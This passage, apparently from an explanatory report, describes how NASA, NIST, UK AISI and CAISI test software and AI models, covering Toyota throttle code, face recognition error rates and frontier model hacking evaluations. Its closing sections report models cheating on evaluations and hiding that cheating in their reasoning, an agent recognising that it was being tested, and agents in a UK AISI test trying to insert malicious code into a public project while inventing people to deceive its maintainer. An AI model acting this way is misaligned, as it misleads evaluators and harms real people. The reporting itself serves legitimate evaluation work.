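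The other possible cause was a software failure. The main processor would have to open the throttle by itself while still controlling fuel and ignition normally, and a second processor monitoring it would have to miss the problem. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way this could happen.

The team began with static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. The engineers used three commercial and research tools because each tends to find different defects. In Toyota's code, many parts of the program shared one large area of memory, so one part could change data that another was using. The tools could not fully analyse this sharing, so the engineers had to check some of it by hand.

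NASA also used model checking. An engineer writes a simplified model of part of a program, and a tool called Spin searches every possible order of events for one that breaks a stated rule. This can expose errors that ordinary tests would almost never trigger, but any proof applies only to the model. NASA modelled the parts most likely to cause acceleration, including those that read the pedal and drive the throttle motor. Spin found some potential problems, but all required delays that NASA considered unrealistic, and NASA could not link any to unintended acceleration.

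For the hardware, NASA tested electrical faults on bench simulators and on six cars bought from owners who had complained. Engineers also exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used in certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. The team could not observe what was happening inside the engine computer during tests, so it relied partly on its software models and chip diagrams.

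NHTSA meanwhile investigated 58 Camry crashes, most of which had usable data from a recorder in the car. It judged that 40 involved unintended acceleration, and attributed one of these to a trapped pedal and the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking. This evidence did not depend on inspecting the software, and it suggests that an electronic fault could explain few of these crashes.

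### No fault found

NASA found no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings described in the complaints. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause, but it did not conclude that they were safe. NASA warned in its report that failing to find proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur". Its engineers thought that no reasonable amount of testing could show that software this complex had no errors.

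Officials stated NASA's finding more strongly than NASA had. NASA reported that, "with the tools utilized" in the study, it had found no software defect that would by itself cause unintended acceleration. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) left out the qualification about the tools. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's February 2011 announcement, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

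NHTSA closed its investigation of the electronics and said it would consider requiring brakes that override the accelerator, data recorders in all new cars, and keyless ignitions that drivers can turn off in an emergency. Considering a brake override was sensible because the study had not fully settled the cause, and NASA had found that an override would protect drivers whether the cause was mechanical, electronic or a software error.

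### What the critics could not check

Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011), in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, argued that nobody outside NASA's study could confirm its results. Their firm, Safety Research & Strategies, had followed the Toyota complaints since 2009. NHTSA had blacked out parts of the reports to protect Toyota's confidential information, and although it restored some of the text in April 2011, much of the software appendix stayed hidden. Even the number of tasks the throttle computer runs is missing. Another laboratory could not repeat the analysis without negotiating its own access to the code.

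Kane and colleagues also questioned the study's independence. The NHTSA officials who directed it had overseen earlier investigations that cleared Toyota's electronics. Exponent, a consultancy working for Toyota's lawyers, had analysed the warranty claims, and NHTSA had not named it as the source of the analysis. Exponent's role is a serious objection because the warranty claims were a main reason for dismissing the double fault. The critics added that NASA's team had no specialist in car electronics and so could not easily challenge what Toyota's engineers told it.

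Other criticisms were weaker. Kane and colleagues claimed that NASA never carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method of listing how each part can fail and what would happen as a result, but the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012) reproduces part of one from NASA's report.

### The Bookout trial

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a lawsuit over the fatal crash of a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout. The plaintiffs' main software witness, Michael Barr, had also studied the Camry's code and reached a different conclusion from NASA's. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) and *Embedded Expert* (Middleboro Review, 2013) describe the different conditions under which the two teams had worked.

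| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Client | NHTSA | Lawyers suing Toyota |
| Team | About 30 engineers, covering hardware as well as software | Seven engineers, reviewing the code |
| Time with the code | Four months in 2010 | About 15 months from January 2012 |
| Help from Toyota | Daily meetings with its engineers | None reported |
| Report | Public, with parts blacked out | 800 pages, held by the lawyers |

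Barr testified that the software's safety features had "defects or gaps". His argument centred on what the court called Task X, one of the many tasks that the main processor runs in turn. An error that corrupted a small part of the computer's memory could stop Task X while the rest of the program carried on. The throttle could then stay open, because Task X helped to control it.

The second processor was supposed to catch this. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) explains, from the trial materials, that the processor would detect a contradiction about 200 milliseconds after the driver next pressed or released the brake. It would then return the throttle to idle and stall the engine about three seconds later. But Barr argued that if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, this protection would work only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few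 people would do in a car that was speeding up.

NASA had identified this kind of failure, an error in the main processor that the second processor did not detect, but had found no way for the code to cause it. Barr believed he had found one. He had more time to examine the software, and his team could build on NASA's published work. But his clients needed him to find a defect, whereas NASA had no stake in the lawsuit.

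Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that NASA counted 7,134 violations of a set of industry coding rules, while Barr counted 81,514. Part of the difference arises because NASA checked only 35 of the rules. Breaking a coding rule makes errors more likely but does not necessarily cause one.

Bookout's car had no recorder of the driver's actions, so nobody could show directly what had happened. The plaintiffs pointed to skid marks as evidence that she had been braking. The jury found against Toyota, and the company settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. They had decided only that software probably caused this one crash, and Barr could be right about it even if most of the other drivers who complained had pressed the wrong pedal.

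The public could check Barr's work no better than NASA's. Only a redacted version of his report was in the public court files, according to an EE Times article reproduced in *what toyota did* (2013).

### "Justified" but "troubling"

NHTSA had also asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its handling of the complaints. The council's 16-member committee published its conclusions in January 2012, just as Barr's team was starting work. It found the decision to close the investigation "justified", based on the crash recorders, NHTSA's earlier investigations and NASA's study. The committee did not examine the code itself.

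The National Research Council called it "troubling" that NHTSA could not answer questions about the electronics convincingly without extensive help from NASA. Electronic throttles were simple compared with the systems carmakers were developing, so NHTSA would face harder questions.

The National Research Council committee wanted NHTSA to be able to judge carmakers' explanations and to know when it needed outside experts. It did not expect NHTSA to employ every kind of specialist or to oversee designs as closely as the FAA does. It recommended that NHTSA set up a standing panel of technical advisers, review the skills its defect investigators needed, and become more involved in writing the industry's safety standards.

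These proposals would have made NHTSA a more informed customer, which hiring NASA once could not do. The nuclear regulator has staff who use the national laboratories' computer codes year after year, and the FAA worked with NASA on windshear for about a decade. NHTSA had NASA's engineers for ten months to answer one question, mostly about one car model. When Barr challenged the answer three years later, NHTSA needed people who could compare his analysis with NASA's, and it needed access to Toyota's code, which had stayed with the company.

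In 2012 NHTSA told CNNMoney that it had already begun to strengthen its expertise in electronics (*U.S. auto safety agency NHTSA needs improvement*). It had promised in its 2011 report to hire more specialists if funding allowed. In October 2014 it asked for public comments on possible safety rules for car electronics, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Software Promises and Perils*. Deborah Hersman, who once led the federal board that investigates transport accidents, later told E&E News that NHTSA, with about 600 employees, still needed to focus on "understanding coding rather than the carburetor".

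## How NIST tests companies' software on data they never see

NASA's engineers had to read Toyota's code because the fault they were looking for was too rare to find by driving cars. Mistakes in face recognition are easier to produce and count, so NIST can measure them without seeing any code. Developers send NIST a finished program, and NIST runs it on sequestered test data, which the developers never see.

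### From submission to ranking

Face recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. Verification compares two photographs, for example to check that a traveller matches a passport, while identification searches a database for a face.

NIST first publishes an interface, which specifies the commands a program must accept and the form its answers must take. The developer adapts its software to the interface and runs it through a validation package, which lets NIST check that the program gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's. The developer then encrypts the software and sends it to NIST.

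Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, developers submit compiled software, machine instructions that people cannot easily read. NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information, use it only for the test and give it to nobody else without permission.

NIST runs the program on its own machines, using photographs that government agencies took for visas, border checks, arrests and similar purposes. It mixes pairs of photographs of the same person with pairs of different people, so that the order does not reveal the answer. NIST then publishes the results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software, so it cannot hide a bad result by withdrawing.

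The firm can keep its source code because NIST needs only the program's answers. NIST keeps the photographs to itself because a developer who had them could train its software on them and score well without getting better at recognising new faces. The FAA's windshear test had this weakness, since NASA gave the vendors its simulated storms in advance. Keeping the photographs within the government is also in the interest of the people who appear in them.

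Developers can still learn a little about hidden data from their scores. A firm that submitted a new version every week could keep whichever changes happened to raise its scores on NIST's photographs. NIST therefore accepts only one submission every four months from each developer in its main face tests. It also updates its test data, and in 2025 it suspended the tests until 8 September to add new datasets and upgrade its computers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

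### Two error rates and one threshold

The operator of a face recognition system chooses a threshold, the similarity score at which two photographs count as the same person. The software can then make two kinds of mistake. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs, which show one person twice, that it wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs, which show two different people, that it wrongly accepts:

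FNMR = genuine pairs scoring below the threshold ÷ all genuine pairs

FMR = impostor pairs scoring at or above the threshold ÷ all impostor pairs

Suppose NIST tests a program on 10,000 genuine pairs and 1 million impostor pairs. These invented results show what happens as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.4% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
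| 60 | 100 | 1% | 30 | 0.003% |
| 70 | 300 | 3% | 1 | 0.0001% |

A phone maker might choose 70, because an owner whom the phone rejects can simply try again, while a false match lets in a stranger. A casino that checks every visitor against photographs of 10,000 banned gamblers has a harder choice. At a threshold of 60, each comparison has only a 0.003 per cent chance of a false match, but the chance that an innocent visitor matches at least one of the 10,000 is:

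1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000 ≈ 0.26

About one innocent visitor in four would set off an alarm. At 70, about one in a hundred would, but the casino would miss more of the people it had banned. Some programs do not search by comparing faces one at a time, so NIST also tests searches directly.

Measuring errors this rare takes many photographs. If a program makes no mistakes in N independent comparisons, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that a false match rate is below one in a million therefore takes at least 3 million comparisons. In practice it takes more, because testers use the same photograph in several comparisons, so the comparisons are not fully independent. Few private testers could assemble enough photographs, but governments collect suitable ones in the course of their work.

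### The 2019 study of demographic groups

One overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. By 2019 researchers had shown that some commercial software was poor at identifying the sex of Black women. Many people cited this as evidence that face recognition was biased, although face recognition compares two photographs, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex from one. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured face recognition itself in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*.

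NIST researchers ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, pictures from visa and immigration benefit applications, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

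They kept each program's threshold the same for every group, as most real systems do. Many academic studies had compared groups at equal false match rates instead, which hides any difference in those rates.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the immigration application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Women's rates were two to five times men's. Children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

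Several programs from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training affect these rates. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, and doing so is difficult under NIST's method because the training data stays with the firm.

False non-matches depended more on the quality of the photograph. In the mugshots, which police take under standard conditions, Black people had the lowest rate. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

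Search software from several developers, including the French company Idemia, showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. NIST noted that the most equitable search programs were also among the most accurate.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* defends the technology by pointing to its low error rates. In one example from the NIST study, the false match rate was 0.1 per cent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. The trade group also argues that the weakest programs were often early versions that companies were unlikely to sell.

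The first argument is reasonable for unlocking a phone but much weaker for searches. If a system compared each person with 1,000 others from the same group, about 63 per cent of Black women and 10 per cent of white men would get at least one false match at those rates.

### Accuracy in 2026

Developers have since made face recognition much more accurate. NIST had results for more than 350 verification programs in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million, even the program ranked 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08 per cent of pairs showing the same person.

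Patrick Grother, who led the 2019 study, gave a talk on the state of the technology in June 2026. He writes in his slides, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), that a search with a recent leading program will succeed every time if the database holds a fairly recent picture of the person and the photographs are good enough. The remaining failures mostly involve very poor photographs, injuries, children and people who have aged a lot. For example, a 2024 program from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5 per cent of girls and 22.3 per cent of boys when it searched for people photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier. Identical twins still cause false matches.

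Large differences between groups remain too. Grother showed results for a program from Innovatrics, one of the most accurate developers, using a single threshold worldwide. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a 15-fold difference. A border agency that tested the program mainly on Europeans would badly underestimate how often it mistook one West African for another.

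NIST can influence what developers work on by changing what it publishes. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that firms entering the tests mainly had an incentive to reduce false non-matches, and that NIST planned to push them towards equal false match rates across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each verification program's lowest and highest false match rates among those groups, and the ratio between them, so a buyer can see which firms have narrowed the gap.

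### How the results affect buyers and regulators

NIST does not license or certify face recognition, and firms that quote their results must add that NIST does not endorse them. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that many public and private customers still expect a NIST evaluation, and that some contracts require one. Firms advertise good results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August after doing well in the search test. Public rankings can also show weaker firms what is possible. A NIST employee told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that seeing a rival do better could send developers "back to the drawing board".

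NIST is closer to a gatekeeper for fingerprint software, because the federal government uses NIST's MINEX III test to decide whether the software meets the requirements for federal identity cards. This influence comes from the government's rules for the cards, not from any power of NIST's own over software firms.

The tests can also help a regulator that has no face recognition laboratory, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that mislead their customers. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, a Californian software company, had no evidence for its claims that its face recognition was among the most accurate on the market and had no gender or racial bias. NIST's test results undermined these claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The company had also said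 it trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used pictures of about 100,000 people.

IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made its order final in January 2025. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the order lasts 20 years. The order forbids the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the company may claim its software is unbiased only if it can show "competent and reliable testing".

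The case shows that a measurement can matter even when no law sets a minimum standard. NIST had no power over IntelliVision, and the FTC only had to compare the company's advertising with the evidence, without deciding how accurate face recognition should be. The same approach would not work against a firm that sold poor software and made no claims about it. When Grother and colleagues published their study, nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was acceptable for any use of face recognition.

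### What a good ranking leaves out

Because entry is voluntary, a firm that expects a bad result can stay away. In 2020 the face recognition company Rank One complained that several prominent competitors had not submitted verification software for at least three years, and it advised customers to avoid them, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Rank One stood to gain from saying so, but a buyer can reasonably ask a missing firm why it did not take part.

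A firm may also sell something different from what it submitted. Under NIST's agreement, the software need not be commercially available or in use anywhere. This lets researchers enter prototypes, but it also lets a firm submit a version too slow or expensive to sell. NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card identy+0001*, a fingerprint report from February 2026, states that the agency did not verify the product names the developer supplied. A buyer could require the tested version in the contract and check that the delivered software gives the same scores on a sample of photographs.

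A program that was good when an agency bought it years ago may have fallen behind newer ones. Grother's slides include two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, while programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. He recommends that agencies update their software regularly and write contracts that allow it.

Conditions in use can be much worse than in the laboratory. The 2019 study did not include pictures from the internet or surveillance video. Very small faces can produce false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows two different people receiving a high similarity score when one picture was only 32 by 24 pixels. Grother and colleagues therefore advised owners to test their software on their own photographs. The Department of Homeland Security has also run a simulated field test of whole systems, according to Biometric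 Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

The people using the software also make errors. Police often set the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates. If the suspect is not in the database, an officer has to reject all of them, and people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother's slides cover two men who were wrongly arrested, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Better software reduces the risk of such arrests, but a NIST ranking doesn't measure how carefully police check the candidates.

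### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began to offer sequestered tests for other kinds of AI through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). AITE is separate from the work of CAISSI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models. Under NIST's road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations can take part in two ways. Data providers supply unpublished data and a task, and learn how well leading models perform it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others.

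Anyone who accepts the rules can apply, and a model must work with NIST's interface. NIST treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. It plans to name each model on a public leaderboard and publish the uncertainty in its scores. The platform opened with three tests, all of which give the model text and images. NIST's *AITE Overview* and *AITE Test Results* describe the tests and the first results, where a lower score is better.

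| Subject | What the model must do | Trials | Measure | First score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | Estimate the probability that a chart shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants has been identified correctly | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.56 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the two error rates | 0.07 |

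The scores come from one unnamed open-source model released in autumn 2025, so they mainly show that the platform works. On the genome test, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss, which would have an average error rate of 0.5. The model might have done better with different instructions or an example to follow, a problem that hardly arises when testing face recognition software.

AITE could be useful to regulators because a data provider does not have to publish its data or build a test system. A health agency, for instance, could find out how well several models read its records. But NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase and is far from its goal of hundreds. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against assuming that a model will do as well on new tasks as it did on the few in AITE.

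### Applying the method to general-purpose models

Hidden questions, a common scoring method and results published by name would all be useful for testing general-purpose models, but the questions would be harder to keep hidden than in face recognition tests. NIST can run face recognition software on its own machines, but companies usually run their most capable models on their own servers. If NIST sends its questions there, the company could store them and train on them. NIST could write new questions for every round, rely on the company's promise to delete the questions, or ask for a copy of the model's weights, which companies guard closely.

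A company can also change a model on its servers without changing the model's name. Compiled software stays the same until the developer submits another version, so NIST can repeat an old test if it finds a mistake. To repeat a test of a model on a company's servers, NIST would need the company to preserve the exact version tested.

Scoring is another difficulty. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but a medical question or a programming task can have many good answers. AITE avoids this problem by asking for a yes, a no or a set of probabilities, which are easy to score but cover only a small part of what people use these models for.

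NIST has also tried other approaches. In its NIST GenAI programme, some participants' systems generate text, images or other material and others try to detect it, so the tests don't need a single correct output. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) used red-teaming and realistic scenarios, with written descriptions of what counted as unsafe behaviour. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework to help organisations design their own AI evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Such tests may suit each organisation better, but they will make it harder to compare models across organisations.

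A model's safeguards also have two error rates, one for dangerous requests they allow and one for harmless requests they block. A filter that blocks more dangerous requests will usually block more harmless ones too, so neither rate alone shows how well the filter works. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 independent test questions, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That limit holds only if the test questions resemble the ones people ask, but someone trying to misuse a model will keep rewording a request until it works.

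## How public bodies test frontier models, and what the results change

The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a public body responsible for evaluating frontier models, but only the EU's can compel a company to act.

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, informs the British and allied governments about new risks, and researches ways to reduce them. Its listed research areas include whether a model could help with cyber attacks, copy itself or manipulate people.

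NIST directs CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI assesses both American and foreign models, and its assessments of foreign models include checks for hidden backdoors. It also represents the United States abroad, opposing other countries' rules for American models when the government considers those rules burdensome.

Neither body can make a company submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has to listen to CAISSI, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can enforce the AI Act by demanding information from a company or fining it.

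### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how these bodies work. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release. UK AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*.

Testers begin by choosing a risk. Hacking was an obvious choice for Mythos Preview, and UK AISI had run hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones.

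They then need tasks, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of characters. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from the first survey to full control.

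A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. If one attempt fails, the model can then use the results to try something else. Engineers call a model working this way an agent. UK AISI has published Inspect, its software for running such tests, and CAISSI uses it too.

The testers also limit how long the agent may keep trying, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on the range, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. Its score is therefore a minimum, because an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably get further. CAISI sets a much smaller budget for its own capture-the-flag tests, so the two institutes could get different scores from the same model without either making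 a mistake.

UK AISI compares its tasks with the work of human experts, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This makes a model's result easier to understand, but an estimate is weaker evidence than measured times for real experts. The comparison also does not show how much the model would help a less skilled attacker. According to NIST, CAISI is consulting on guidance for measuring that help, which researchers call uplift.

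The developer needs to hear about weaknesses while it can still fix them. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it worked with UK AISI, the US government and private testers to attack the model's safeguards. This work took thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Finally, the institute publishes a summary. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 of its 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

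Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the attack but give only a rough idea of how often. If the attempts were independent, the result is consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network on the way.

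A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower was new. A government using the April result to judge the risk to industrial systems would have been out of date by mid-May.

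The simulated networks in UK AISI's tests had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. NASA had a similar problem with its simulated storms, though it could check at least one of them against a flight through the real storm. UK AISI cannot do a similar check because it has no safe way to have a model attack a real company.

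### Checking what developers claim

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISSI used nine benchmarks, which it chose before seeing the results. It built PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and the models' developers had never seen the tasks. The results on four of the nine benchmarks show how much the choice of test matters.

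| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions, public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software faults, public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs, unpublished | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: capture-the-flag hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test but 16 points behind on PortBench, the unpublished one, possibly because DeepSeek's training data included the public tasks or similar ones. But PortBench is also harder for all three models, which leaves more room for differences to appear. DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, and a company can make its model look better by leaving out tests the model does badly on.

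To turn the results into a lag in months, CAISSI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISSI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points:

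10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would have 14 to 1 odds of success, or a success rate of about 93 per cent. CAISI estimates DeepSeek's lag by finding when the best American models had similar scores.

A single score is convenient for comparing countries but less useful for judging a particular danger. DeepSeek scored at least 95 per cent on all three mathematics benchmarks but solved about a third of the hacking tasks, and the formula uses both results to estimate one general ability. UK AISI looked only at hacking and put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the best closed models.

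GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISSI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. According to the assessment, staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers under CAISSI's control. They did not need permission from the developer, Z.ai, which never saw the unpublished questions. To check their setup, they first reproduced two scores that Z.ai had reported. They also used an instruction that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower.

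Z.ai had compared GLM-5.2's coding ability with that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found that the model performed significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, but still judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but not technical tasks that could serve either attack or defence. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Better refusals would have limited benefit, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

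### A joint British and American test

The two institutes have tested models together since 2024, when they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made available on 16 July. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISSI (2026) published preliminary results on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

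They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model is given the fix and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
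| ExploitBench: flaws used to gain the most serious kind of control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |

The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the comparison reflects what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. Kimi K3 was well behind, but it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Three months earlier, the only model UK AISI had tested that could do so was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

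The joint test was quick but narrow. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Readers should also treat small differences on that benchmark with caution. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in the joint report and 21.4 per cent in the report CAISSI had published six days earlier, perhaps because the set-up or scoring changed.

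### When the model cheats

A high score is misleading if the model found a way around the task. In late 2025 NIST described two forms of this in CAISI's records. A model may find an existing answer, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution, or it may exploit a weakness in the scoring. In one test, the scoring program could not distinguish between a model using a particular software flaw and one overloading the server until it crashed. At least 4.8 per cent of attempts at that test succeeded only through cheating, compared with 0.3 per cent or less on the other benchmarks CAISI examined.

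UK AISI later counted attempts to cheat in its hacking tests, whether or not they worked. It used another AI model to search the test records, and had people check the search method against known examples. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1 per cent. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so UK AISI thought the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

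Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Less than half the time, the models described their cheating as wrong. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

UK AISI's staff therefore read through the records before publishing a score, and they believe no undetected cheating has inflated their results. They cannot be certain, because their count would not include cheating they failed to detect. Checking also takes time that a tester may not have just before a release. Cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.

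### When the model may know it is a test

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model that recognises a test could also hide an ability or behave better than usual, and so look safer than it is. Testers try to prevent this by making the test resemble ordinary use, but models are good at picking up clues. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment in which it ran an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

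A model might also make the opposite mistake and do something harmful in a test because it thinks nothing in the test is real. UK AISI ran into this problem in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests began to target real people.

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of harm but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

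The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The agents had been active since 25 July but went unnoticed because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke out of the task's limits in runs with correct instructions.

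UK AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its early evidence was mixed. What a developer should do depends on whether the model understood this. If it knowingly deceived a stranger, the developer needs to change how it trains the model. If it thought the stranger was part of an exercise, clearer instructions might prevent most of the problem, but people would face the same risk until the developer made that change.

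UK AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and promised to monitor tests as they run. It also based a new test on the incident. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### What developers and governments do with the results

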